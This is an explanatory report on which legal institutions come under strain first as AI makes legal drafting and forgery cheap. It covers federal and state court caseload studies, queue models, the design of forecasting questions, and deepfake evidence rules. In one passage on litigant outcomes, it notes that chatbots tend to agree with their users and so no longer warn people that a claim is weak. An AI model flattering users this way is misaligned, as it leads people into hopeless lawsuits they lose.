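# Forecasting which legal institutions break first under increasingly capable AI

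## What it means for a legal institution to break

Legal institutions are the bodies and settled practices that apply law, such as courts, tribunals (which work much like courts but hear one kind of dispute), licensing boards and the jury system. Most of them took their present form when it took time, money or training to draft a lawsuit, forge a recording, give professional advice, imitate an artist or negotiate a deal. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made all of these easier, and lawyers, judges and researchers disagree about which part of the legal system will break first. This is hard to settle, partly because people use the word "break" for different events.

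### Institution, doctrine, strain, failure, adaptation

A small claims court, where a tenant might sue for a withheld deposit, is a legal institution. A doctrine is a body of legal rules that courts apply to one kind of dispute. For example, when a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor, the court applies the doctrine of negligence and asks whether the shop took reasonable care. Either can break without the other. A court can hear cases on time but apply a doctrine that no longer fits them, and even a sound doctrine is of little use to a tenant who waits three years for a hearing.

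Strain is a measurable rise in load, delay, error or inconsistency while the institution still does its job. A small claims court is under strain if it used to hear deposit claims within six weeks and now takes ten. An institution fails when it no longer does its job for most of the people who depend on it, or when people widely bypass it. The same court has failed once landlords routinely keep deposits because they know hardly any tenant will wait for a hearing. Adaptation is a change of rules, staffing, tools or practice that lets an institution keep doing its job under new conditions. For example, the court could add a second judge on Thursday evenings.

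The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, has come under strain and tried to adapt. In a March 2026 email included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*, the Commission's general manager, Murray Furlong, reported that staff were processing 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. By September the Commission had limited settlement conferences to one hour; previously they could run past two. *Shortened settlement conferences at Fair Work Commission driven by heavy caseloads* (So, 2026) reports that the Commission's president, Adam Hatcher, said the alternative was to change nothing and let waiting times grow.

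The legal profession's criticism of the shorter conferences matters to the definition because a change is an adaptation only if the institution still does its job afterwards. A tribunal that kept its waiting times down by charging a fee that most dismissed workers could not pay would have failed, even though its statistics would look healthy. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies AI-assisted surges in requests to governments. It warns that the remedies officials can deploy fastest, such as fees and in-person appointments, also deter poorer and more vulnerable users.

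A rising caseload also doesn't have to cause delay. According to the *2025 IRC Annual Report*, new matters at the NSW Industrial Relations Commission, a state tribunal, rose from 950 to 1,127 in 2025, while the share of decisions its members handed down within 12 weeks rose from 81% to 88%.

Judges had to distinguish strain from failure long before AI. The European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to a hearing within a reasonable time, and the European Court of Human Rights does not accept heavy workload as an excuse for delay. According to a summary of the case law on legalblog.ie, however, a state is not liable for a temporary backlog if it takes reasonably prompt remedial action. The Court ruled against Belgium over excessive delays in Brussels that it found to be "of a structural nature", as Belga News Agency's *Belgium condemned for structural backlog of courts in Brussels*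 reports. It is therefore useful to ask how long a backlog has lasted and whether anyone has acted on it. The Court's test concerns a state's duty to the person who complains, though, while failure as defined here requires that most users lose out. Repair is also common. The Council of Europe's *New thematic factsheet on the excessive length of proceedings* collects measures that more than 30 states took in response to the Court's judgments.

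### Four meanings of "break"

In the most familiar sense, a legal institution breaks when its work piles up, which is usually measured by the number of unfinished cases and the time a case takes. The number of new cases can understate the workload, because cases can also get longer. Schmitz and colleagues distinguish a rise in the number of requests from a rise in the complexity of each one. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, they found some submissions of more than 4,000 pages.

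A second meaning is that decisions become unreliable. The court keeps to its timetable but decides more cases wrongly, for instance because a judge admits a forged recording or excludes a genuine one. This is harder to see than a backlog because nobody keeps a register of wrong decisions, though reversals on appeal give a rough measure. Heavy caseloads can also make decisions less reliable if judges keep up by reading less carefully.

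An institution can also break when people bypass it by settling privately, going to a commercial arbitrator, or asking a chatbot instead of seeing a lawyer. In this sense, an institution that gets little use may be failing. A licensing board that receives few complaints, for example, may be supervising a shrinking share of the advice people rely on. An institution can break in this way even if its former users are no worse off, and some of them surely are not.

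Finally, a rule may no longer determine an answer. Copyright law protects the work of an author, but the word "author" does not settle who, if anyone, is the author of a picture that a model made from a one-line request. Judges still have to decide such cases, so the failure shows up as different outcomes in similar cases until an appeal court or a legislature settles the question.

Much of the apparent disagreement about which legal institutions break first comes from mixing these meanings of "break". For example, a court can have an enormous backlog while applying clear rules, and a copyright doctrine can't have a backlog at all.

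### What each area of law takes for granted

Court capacity rests on the assumption that filing a case takes effort. Few courts ever limited how many claims people may bring, because the effort of filing kept the number down. Schmitz and colleagues attribute the resilience of the hardest-hit services in their data to "friction rather than design". *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) presents a small model of this effect, in which a person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, go to court alone (a self-represented litigant, "pro se" in American usage), or drop the matter, and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Let c be the lawyer's fee, d the cost of drafting the papers oneself, a the share of that cost which AI removes, and s and w the chances of winning alone and with a lawyer. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between (1 −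 a)d/s and (c − (1 − a)d)/(w − s).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins half the time, while a person alone wins one time in five and spends $1,000 worth of effort on drafting. Without AI, going alone is the best option for claims worth between $5,000 and about $13,300. If AI cuts the drafting effort by 90%, the range widens to between $500 and about $16,300. The claims added at the bottom are new cases that nobody would have brought before. A lawyer would have brought the claims added at the top anyway, so they change only the quality of the papers and not the number of cases. The model holds the chances of winning fixed, and the effect is weaker where a claim needs only a short form.

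Lawyers' filings also relied on human effort. Three Florida judges rebuked a family attorney who had used AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

The law of evidence relies on recordings being hard to fake. Before a court considers a recording, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that it is what they claim it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is often enough. This rule was sensible when imitating a voice convincingly required a studio and a skilled mimic.

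Professional licensing rests on the assumption that advice comes from licensed people. A licensing board examines people, admits them, and can end their careers, but a chatbot has taken no examination and has no career to end. The rules against unauthorised practice, which reserve certain work for licensed professionals, are likewise written for human offenders.

Copyright law is based on the assumptions that works have human authors and that copying is limited. Under fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, a judge weighs a particular use of a particular work. Training a model can involve millions of works at once, and the model's output may imitate an author's style without reproducing any one text.

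Liability and contract law depend on tracing harms and promises to a person. A court must identify someone who failed to take care in a negligence case, or someone who agreed in a contract case. An AI agent, a system that acts for a user, such as by sending messages or buying goods, puts a chain of steps between the person and the result. The user, the company that deployed the agent, and the developer of the underlying model can each claim that another is responsible.

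By late 2026, drafting legal text is the clearest example of a task AI has made easier. Hatcher used ChatGPT to produce an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of this year's civil suits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. AI has also made forgery easier. The 84 cases in Schmitz and colleagues' study include false medical certificates made with AI to claim disability benefit in Brazil. In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. They found no sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own.

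### Turning "which breaks first" into questions with answers

The question "Which breaks first?" cannot be answered as worded. A forecaster can instead ask several narrower questions, each naming an event, a closing date and a source that will show whether the event happened. The questions below are examples, one for each area. All but the first count only events after 1 January 2027.

| Area | Event | Closing date | Data source |
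|---|---|---|---|
| Court capacity | The Fair Work Commission misses its published time standard for 2026–27 | 30 June 2027 | The Commission's annual report |
| Evidence | A US federal appeals court orders a new trial because the jury relied on an AI-made recording | 31 December 2028 | The courts' published opinions |
| Licensing | A US state enacts a statute letting an AI system give legal advice with no licensed lawyer answerable for it | 31 December 2028 | The state's published statutes |
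| Copyright | Two US federal appeals courts give opposite answers on whether training a generative model on protected works is fair use | 31 December 2028 | The courts' published opinions |
| Liability and contract | A US state's highest court refuses to enforce a purchase because an AI agent made it without the user's approval | 31 December 2028 | The court's published opinions |

The first of these events to occur would not necessarily mark the first institution to break, because the events are not equally serious. One new trial is much less serious than a tribunal that runs late all year. The licensing event is also ambiguous, because some would call such a statute the collapse of the profession's boundary and others a sensible adaptation.

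The first question needs precise wording, which the Fair Work Commission's *Corporate Plan 2025-2026* makes possible. The plan sets a standard of finalising 50% of matters within 8 weeks and 90% within 16. Staff measure the time from the day someone lodges an application to the day they enter the final result on the electronic file, and the figure covers every matter finalised in the year. The Commission misses the standard if it falls short of either percentage for the year ending 30 June 2027. The plan schedules the 2025–26 results for an annual report in October 2026, so the 2026–27 results should follow in October 2027.

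The question also has to fix the standard in advance. The plan carries the same targets forward to 2028–29, but the Commission says it intends to review them. After a meeting of its judges in 2025, for example, the Federal Court of Australia amended its own target for the time judges take to hand down judgment. The question should therefore use the 8- and 16-week targets, whatever a later plan provides, and should be void if the annual report omits the figures.

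Small gaps in wording have spoiled forecasts before. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide. Precise wording can also cause problems. The same paper describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of the forecasting platform Metaculus say that a question's title should match its resolution conditions. Here that means the title should say "miss its time standard" and leave out words like "collapse".

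The Commission's measure also has a gap, because it counts only finished matters. Suppose a tribunal finalises 1,000 matters in a year, 920 of them within 16 weeks. It passes, with 92%. If it also clears 200 old files that year, the share drops to 77% and it misses, though it has done more work and its users are better off. A tribunal can raise its share by leaving hard files unfinished. A careful forecaster would also ask how many matters are on hand.

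There is evidence on both sides of the forecast. In January 2026 the Commission's members had 45% more matters on hand than a year earlier and its staff had 55% more, according to Furlong's email. The Commission also calculated that, if it changed nothing, the wait for a conference in one large class of dismissal disputes would reach 3.5 months within half a year, as So reported. About 15 of the 16 weeks allowed would then pass before the parties met. The Commission is trying to prevent this with the one-hour conference and a pilot in which staff try to contact the parties within 14 days and settle suitable cases informally. The 16-week limit looks more likely to be breached than the 8-week one. If the pilot closes many weak claims early, the 8-week figure could hold up well while the slowest cases push the 16-week figure past its limit.

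A miss would be a sign of strain, far short of failure. Setting thresholds that might signal failure is a separate problem, as is scoring the forecasts. A miss also wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Hatcher thinks AI tools are the main cause of the rise in applications, but Furlong's public statement of May 2026, among the papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also lists budget constraints, several major cases, and about 1,400 extra matters that followed from a single court ruling. Schmitz and colleagues included a case in their data only if an official or a credible third party had blamed AI, and they still make no causal claim. A question that ends "because of AI" would probably never resolve cleanly, so it is better to forecast the event and argue about the cause separately.

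### The competing views

Most people who hold the views below write about only one of the five areas. Few rank all five, so readers who want an ordering usually have to make the comparison themselves.

- Courts run out of capacity first. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of self-represented litigants in US federal courts, gives one reason: litigants can take up AI tools faster than courts can, which may leave courts with more filings than they can process.
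- Courts lose the ability to test evidence first, because judges and juries can no longer tell a genuine recording from a fake.
- Professional licensing gives way first, as people take their questions to systems that no board supervises.
- Copyright gives way first, since both of its assumptions are under pressure at once.
- Liability and contract fail first, once agents act in ways that no identifiable person chose.
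- The law adapts, and nothing important breaks. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of US federal opinions that mention AI, found that 27% of them concerned AI in the legal process itself, and reads this as a sign that courts are developing norms for its use.
- Institutions decay together, so that asking which goes first misses the way trouble in one spreads to the rest.

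## The view that courts run out of capacity first

Those who expect courts to run short of capacity think AI is removing the effort that used to limit the number of cases, while the number of judges barely changes. A court must hear almost every case that people bring to it, and it cannot hire more judges when cases increase.

### The argument

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, warned in a lecture at the Old Bailey in February 2026 that AI may "vastly increase" the civil, family and tribunal caseload there. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, quote him as saying that almost every small business and individual without a lawyer now uses AI, and that people who once looked for a lawyer now turn first to ChatGPT or Copilot. Vos expects many more claims because a chatbot can turn "a mass of documents and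 personal information into an arguable legal claim" for free.

The forecast as quoted has no number or date, so nobody can score it yet. Tomlinson and Meers, who teach law at King's College London and York, treat it as plausible but unproven. They also ask how AI would have this effect. A chatbot might tell people that a court can deal with their problem, point them to the right tribunal, or write the papers for them. A court could respond to AI-written papers by changing its forms, but that would do nothing about people who have just learned that they have a claim.

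Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, make the other half of the argument, which concerns the number of judges. They compare courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times its usual number, many of them written by chatbots. US federal courts can't close. Only Congress can add judges, the Senate must confirm each one, and the number of posts has grown only modestly since 1990. Judges can't easily work faster either, because interim guidance from 2024 stops them from using AI to draft opinions. If this continues, Shah and Levy think opposing parties may answer each other's easily produced paperwork with more of the same, and federal agencies, which defend many of the affected cases, may face opponents whose costs have fallen while their own have not.

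Neither Vos nor Shah and Levy say that courts will fail before copyright or professional licensing. That ordering is an inference from the fact that courts receive more filings as soon as drafting gets cheaper, without a legislature or appeal court having to act first.

### A queue with numbers

A simple model shows why people worry about modest increases in filings. Suppose a court has one judge, who takes cases in order and can close an average of 100 a month. Cases arrive at random, and the work each one needs varies randomly. In this textbook queue, the average time from filing to closing is 1/(100 − arrivals) months, where arrivals is the average number of cases filed per month.

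| New cases a month | Average time per case | Average cases on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

An increase from 90 to 95 new cases a month adds less than 6% to the load but doubles the average time, because the court's spare capacity halves from ten cases a month to five. Spare capacity matters because cases arrive unevenly. The judge can't save idle hours from a quiet week, so a busy week creates a queue that only later spare time can clear. At 105 new cases a month, the court falls behind by five cases a month, or 60 a year.

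Extra work per case has the same effect as extra cases. If each case took 5% more of the judge's time, the court could close only about 95 a month. With 90 still arriving, the average time would rise from 3 days to 5.7.

The delay also takes time to appear. By the usual formula, such a queue takes about 4 months to settle at 90 new cases a month and nearly 16 months at 95. A court could therefore take on too much work more than a year before its average times fully reflected it.

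The model's absolute times are unrealistic because real cases spend most of their time waiting for the parties, and real courts have several judges, urgent cases and parties who settle. The model is useful for the shape of its curve, which depends on how close a court was to its limit before the increase.

### What has happened in US federal courts

Shah and Levy used administrative records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal year 2005 onwards (the US fiscal year runs from October to September). They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, in which thousands of similar claims arrive together. People without lawyers made up about 11% of the cases until 2022 and 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

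The rise seems to have continued this year. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that is a fiscal-year figure like the earlier ones, it covers seven or eight months and implies 44,000 to 50,000 for the full year, which would be growth of 6% to 21%, after 32% in 2025.

Two features of the rise fit the idea that AI made drafting easier. First, the increase came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while those with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Second, the rise was national. In all but six states, the 2025 count exceeded the highest annual count before AI.

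The share of people suing without a lawyer rose mostly in the kinds of case where drafting is most of the work. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had sued without a lawyer before 2022. They called the 48 types where this was more common "simple", including civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the other 38 "complex", including patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. The courts publish fill-in complaint forms for types that make up 63% of the simple cases, and for none of the complex ones.

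Self-represented cases also came to involve more docket entries. A docket is the court's running list of everything that parties file and judges order in a case. Entries per case in the first 180 days rose 38%, from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Total entries from these cases rose 158% per court, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by nearly 90%. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose 23%. The figures come from the 54 of 94 districts that publish full dockets. Docket entries are only a rough measure of a judge's work, since a one-line notice and a 60-page motion each count as one.

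So far this has not made the cases slower. Self-represented cases from 2023–2025 closed within 180 days at about the same rate as those from 2015–2019. Shah and Levy compared only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, because the newer cases that have already finished are the quick ones, which would make recent years look faster than they were. Outcomes hardly changed either. Judges dismissed about 60% of the cases before AI and 63% after, settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and plaintiffs still won less than 1%.

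Shah and Levy put total federal civil filings in 2025 at 14.4% above the average before AI. With that increase, a court that had been running at 90% of capacity would now receive about 103 cases for every 100 it could handle, and would fall steadily behind. The federal courts weren't visibly falling behind, which is a problem for the simplest version of the capacity argument. Probably they had more than 10% spare capacity, or the new cases take less of a judge's time than the old ones, or judges are spending less time on each case. The records don't show which explanation is right, and less time per case would be a different kind of problem.

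The finding also provides little evidence about 2026 and after. The test counted only cases at least 180 days old, so it stops at cases from the middle of 2025, just when the rise was steepest. With a one-year window, it stops at the end of 2024. In the queue model, delays take more than a year to build up in a busy court.

### Why total filings matter

A second study, *The New Pro Se* by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers much of the same ground with different methods. It analysed about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025, split at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share with self-represented plaintiffs was 11.33% before that date and 16.94% after it. The share was rising by 0.078 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. There was no statistically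 clear jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people took up the tools gradually.

The counts are less alarming than the shares.

| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented plaintiffs | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Represented cases | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |
| All civil filings | 36,697 | 37,765 | +2.9% |

The 2.9% matters because a judge's workload depends on the whole docket. The 55% rise started from a small base, and a fall in cases with lawyers offset nearly half of it. In the model, a 2.9% rise takes a court with 90 cases a month to about 93 and increases the average time from 3 days to just over 4. In a court with 97 cases a month, the same rise would increase the average from 10 days to more than five months. A small national increase could therefore cause serious delays in a few overloaded districts and go unnoticed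 in the rest.

Courts would also have more work, even with no more cases, if some of the new self-represented plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Federal judges must read self-represented plaintiffs' papers generously and often explain procedure that a lawyer would know. *The New Pro Se* found no clear evidence of such switching. Among civil rights cases, both represented and self-represented filings grew, and in the other category that grew fastest, represented cases had begun to decline before ChatGPT.

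Shah and Levy found a larger increase in total filings, 14.4% rather than 2.9%. Most of the difference probably comes from the dates. The smaller figure averages almost three years, including 2023, when little had changed, while the larger one compares 2025 alone with the years before AI. The studies also exclude different cases. Since the increase was accelerating, the larger figure is probably the better guide to what courts face now. But about 12,900 of the extra cases in Shah and Levy's total, or 41% of the growth, had lawyers, so self-represented people did not cause all of it.

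Cohen-Sasson also examined the outcomes of complaints that AI had probably helped to write. The study scored complaints on three features common in chatbot prose: sentences of even length, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. Some people write like that unaided, so the study compared the share of high-scoring complaints with the share before ChatGPT. Among complaints not written on a court form, the excess was 13.9%. The high-scoring complaints cited more law than the others but did worse. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring ones and 53.6% of the rest, and 47.8% of the high-scoring ones ended before the defendant answered, against 39.0% of the rest. Many recent cases are still open, so these gaps could change.

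In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI has removed two filters: the effort of drafting, and the lawyer who told a client that the case was weak, since chatbots tend to agree with their users. The higher dismissal rate is consistent with Shah and Levy's stable outcomes, because a 7.5-point gap in about one in seven complaints changes the overall rate by only about one point.

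This finding may help to explain why federal courts haven't slowed down, because a case that ends before the defendant answers uses little of a judge's time. But a judge or a clerk still has to read the complaint to find out that it is hopeless, and AI can make a weak complaint longer and its flaws harder to spot.

### State courts and the trouble with detecting AI

State and local courts handle more than 90% of civil cases in the United States. Filing there usually costs about half the federal fee of $405, and most state courts accept a simpler complaint. Shah and Levy therefore expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts than in federal ones. Their guess is reasonable, but there is much less evidence about state courts.

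State civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Contract disputes drove the increase, while injury and real estate cases did not rise. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts, a research organization, said administrators don't know for certain whether AI caused it. The increase also came early for AI to be the cause, because the share of self-represented litigants in federal courts was still flat in fiscal 2023.

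In debt collection, a type of contract dispute, the heavy users of AI may be companies. The National Center for State Courts cites Keith Porcaro's argument, in a 2023 *Wired* article, that AI lets debt collectors file small claims in bulk. Most defendants never appear, so the collector wins by default even if the paperwork contains errors. Most debt cases already come from a few large filers. A surge in these filings might put little strain on judges, since an uncontested case takes minutes. The harm would be wrong decisions that nobody challenged, which would not show up in waiting times.

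*Detection Objection*, a November 2026 Stanford University paper, is the first attempt to measure AI-written text in state trial courts, and it mainly shows how hard this is to measure. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County as AI-written, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which makes AI-written text harder to detect, and detector companies may not have trained their products on legal text.

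The researchers wanted examples of complaints that AI had certainly helped to write, so they took nearly 1,000 filings from a public database of cases in which judges had criticised parties for citing decisions that do not exist. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

An invented example shows why two reference groups help. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of old complaints and correctly flags 90% of known AI ones. If it flags 55% of this year's complaints, the best estimate is that AI helped write half of them, because 55% is the average of 20% and 90%. A detector with different settings would flag a different share but should lead to a similar estimate.

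By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third this year. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among self-represented people in the county rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% this year, and that about a third of complaints from lawyers also showed signs of AI. The Stanford researchers call their method conservative. It would tend to miss people who used AI carefully, because the known examples come from people careless enough to cite invented cases in their filings.

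The study measures how people write complaints, so a county could reach 72% without receiving any extra cases. Co-author Dan Ho told Focal News that many self-represented people use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library, and that it could improve their complaints.

### The Georgetown reply

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes the most detailed case against blaming AI for the federal surge. It argues that Shah and Levy claim more than their data support and overlook older reasons why people go to court without a lawyer. Shah and Levy acknowledge that they cannot identify a causal effect, and say only that the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

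According to the critique, filings with and without lawyers began to rise in 2021, after a pandemic dip. That is a fair point about the number of cases, but a general recovery should leave the self-represented share about the same. In Shah and Levy's data, that share was 11.6% in 2022 and 11.4% in 2023, and it rose only after that. *The New Pro Se* gives the critique a little more support. It reports a self-represented share of 13.06% for the last four quarters before ChatGPT, already above the long-run 11.33%, and 19.59% for the last four quarters in the data. About a fifth of the total rise from the long-run share therefore happened before ChatGPT's public release.

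The critique's next explanation is household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, with more people falling behind on car loans and credit cards. People who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would increase the number of self-represented defendants, but in federal court their number fell. Self-represented plaintiffs don't look poorer as a group either. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share of self-represented filers who asked the court to waive the fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Combined with the study's quarterly counts, that means roughly 30% more filers who asked for a waiver and 70% more who didn't. The test isn't conclusive, because some people in financial trouble earn too much to get a waiver.

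Economic hardship has led more people to represent themselves in court before, though estimates of the increase differ. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42% rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012. Law360 reports a rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, using data from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the share of self-represented filings steady throughout the recession. All of these figures are smaller than the recent increase in filings, which was 52% between 2023 and 2025. Debt may well explain part of that increase, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

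Georgetown Law also objects to the comparison of simple and complex cases. Patent holders in the United States earn $256,000 on average, so a group of cases that includes patents will include people who can afford lawyers regardless of AI. This objection is right. Hardship and cheap drafting would both lead to more consumer and civil rights cases, so growth in those cases isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

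Weaker federal enforcement is the explanation that fits best. After the change of administration in January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions by October, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new lawsuits and lost 70% of its lawyers. People whom these agencies might have helped had to sue for themselves, and consumer and civil rights cases are among those that grew. The biggest annual jump, about 10,000 cases, came in fiscal 2025, and weaker enforcement could account for a good part of it. But the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in the year that ended in September 2024, so the change in enforcement can't explain the first three percentage points of the rise. Nor does it explain why each case now produces more paperwork, including cases where both sides have lawyers.

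The critique and the Stanford study largely agree on AI detectors. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023. After that, the flagged share grew every year, from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark behind the tool's reputation did not include legal text, and that detectors often flag people writing in a second language and miss reworded text.

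The single mistake in 800 older complaints is good evidence that false alarms are rare, at least for this kind of document. But the Stanford researchers report that leading detectors, including Pangram, missed AI text in court filings or needed extensive tuning, so the 18% is probably too low. The sample of 200 is also small, so the true rate of flagged complaints could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The upward trend is more certain than the exact rate, because three studies with different methods all found it.

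The critique mistakenly describes the 1,600 complaints behind the 18% figure as filings by self-represented people. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints, which are probably over-represented because the archive depends on uploads from volunteers, who tend to be lawyers, journalists and researchers. The 18% therefore doesn't estimate how many self-represented people use AI, and the 72% in Santa Clara suggests that the true share could be far higher.

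Doubts about detectors don't affect the main finding, because the rise in self-represented cases comes from court records. The detectors were supposed to link the extra cases to AI, and Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts raises a deeper objection to that link than Georgetown Law's. He told Law360 that people use AI to write everything, so finding it in complaints is no surprise. He says nobody has answered whether those people would have sued without it.

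Finally, Georgetown Law objects to calling these plaintiffs a "burden", noting that self-represented people now lose 13% of the time instead of 19% and settle a little more. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because dismissals rose by three points and most dismissals leave a plaintiff with nothing. The claim that represented parties are also adding to the load is better supported, by both the 41% of extra cases and the busier dockets. A court that wants to reduce its workload would need to look beyond people without lawyers.

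### What would separate AI from the other causes

A forecast of court overload depends a good deal on why caseloads are rising. New cases caused by cuts at federal agencies could decline if a later government reversed the cuts, while those caused by cheap drafting should keep growing as more people use AI.

Shah and Levy explain that the question is hard because everyone with an internet connection got the same tools at the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare with. But the competing explanations make different predictions, and researchers could check several of those predictions.

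| Comparison | If AI is the main cause | If debt is the main cause | If weaker enforcement is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts where loan defaults rose a lot or a little | Similar growth in both | More growth where defaults rose a lot | Similar growth in both |
| Cases that federal agencies never pursued | Growth | Growth | Little growth |
| Growth before January 2025 | Yes, as use of AI spread | Yes, as defaults rose | None |
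| New plaintiffs, asked whether they would have sued without AI | Many say no | Most say yes | Most say yes |

The evidence so far supports only part of the table. Filings grew substantially before January 2025, which counts against enforcement as the sole cause. They rose in nearly every state, which fits AI as a cause better than a problem that hit some areas harder than others. Comparing filings with local loan defaults would be the easiest test, since both sets of figures already exist, but nobody seems to have done it. The test would be imperfect because people in poorer districts may also take up AI at a different rate.

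Asking the plaintiffs would come closest to answering Tashea's question. *The New Pro Se* suggests using surveys, interviews and reports from court clerks to find out how much AI use its text measure misses. The same interviews could ask people what they would have done without a chatbot. Their answers would be imperfect, because people are not good at judging such hypotheticals and someone who has just lost a case may well blame the software.

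An experiment would give better evidence. Legal aid offices often have more applicants than they can help. An office could choose by lottery which of the people it turns away get help using an AI drafting tool, then count how many in each group sue. A higher rate among those who got this help would be direct evidence that AI leads to lawsuits that would not otherwise be filed. Many people in the other group would use a chatbot anyway, so the experiment would probably understate the effect.

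## The view that courts lose the ability to test evidence first

A court can keep up with its caseload and still get the facts wrong. People who worry most about evidence think that judges and juries will soon have no dependable way to tell genuine recordings from AI-generated ones. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* quotes Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who has proposed changes to the US rules: "Seeing is no longer believing, expertise is no longer credited". She was arguing that deepfakes are worse than ordinary forgery, which is different from claiming that evidence will fail before court capacity or copyright. That ordering is again an inference, based on the fact that forgers don't need to wait for the law to change.

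### How a recording gets into evidence

In a US federal jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear a recording, and the jury decides whether to believe it. To authenticate a recording under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a recording is genuine should still let the jury hear it if reasonable jurors could disagree.

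The bar for authenticating evidence is low because most exhibits are genuine and the other side can challenge a doubtful one in front of the jury. A witness who knows the speaker's voice can authenticate a recording, and some items, such as newspapers, need no witness under Rule 902. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence whose power to mislead substantially outweighs its value as proof. Many state courts have modelled their rules on the federal ones.

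*Deepfakes in Court*, an article about national security cases, distinguishes the risk that a jury believes a fake from the risk that it disbelieves genuine evidence because somebody called it fake. A stricter test for admitting evidence keeps out more fakes, but it also keeps out genuine recordings whose owners can't prove where they came from.

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake, because people know that convincing fakes exist. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) gives the example of lawyers who claim that someone tampered with genuine police body-camera footage. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics, told Axios that the claim could be persuasive in places where people distrust the police. Defence lawyers have already begun to use this tactic, which the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence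 is a threat to public trust in the courts* calls "the deepfake defense".

### Draft Rule 707: when everyone knows a machine produced the evidence

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has been working on AI since 2023 and has two draft rules. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, explain the distinction behind them, which is between AI output that a party openly offers as such and AI output that a party offers as something else. Draft Rule 707 deals with the first kind.

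Suppose a police officer runs a still from a shop's security camera through a facial recognition program, and the program matches it to a suspect. If a human expert had compared the faces, the prosecution would have to show under Rule 702 that the expert used reliable methods and applied them properly. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when an officer just runs a program, and the defence has nobody to question about how the program works.

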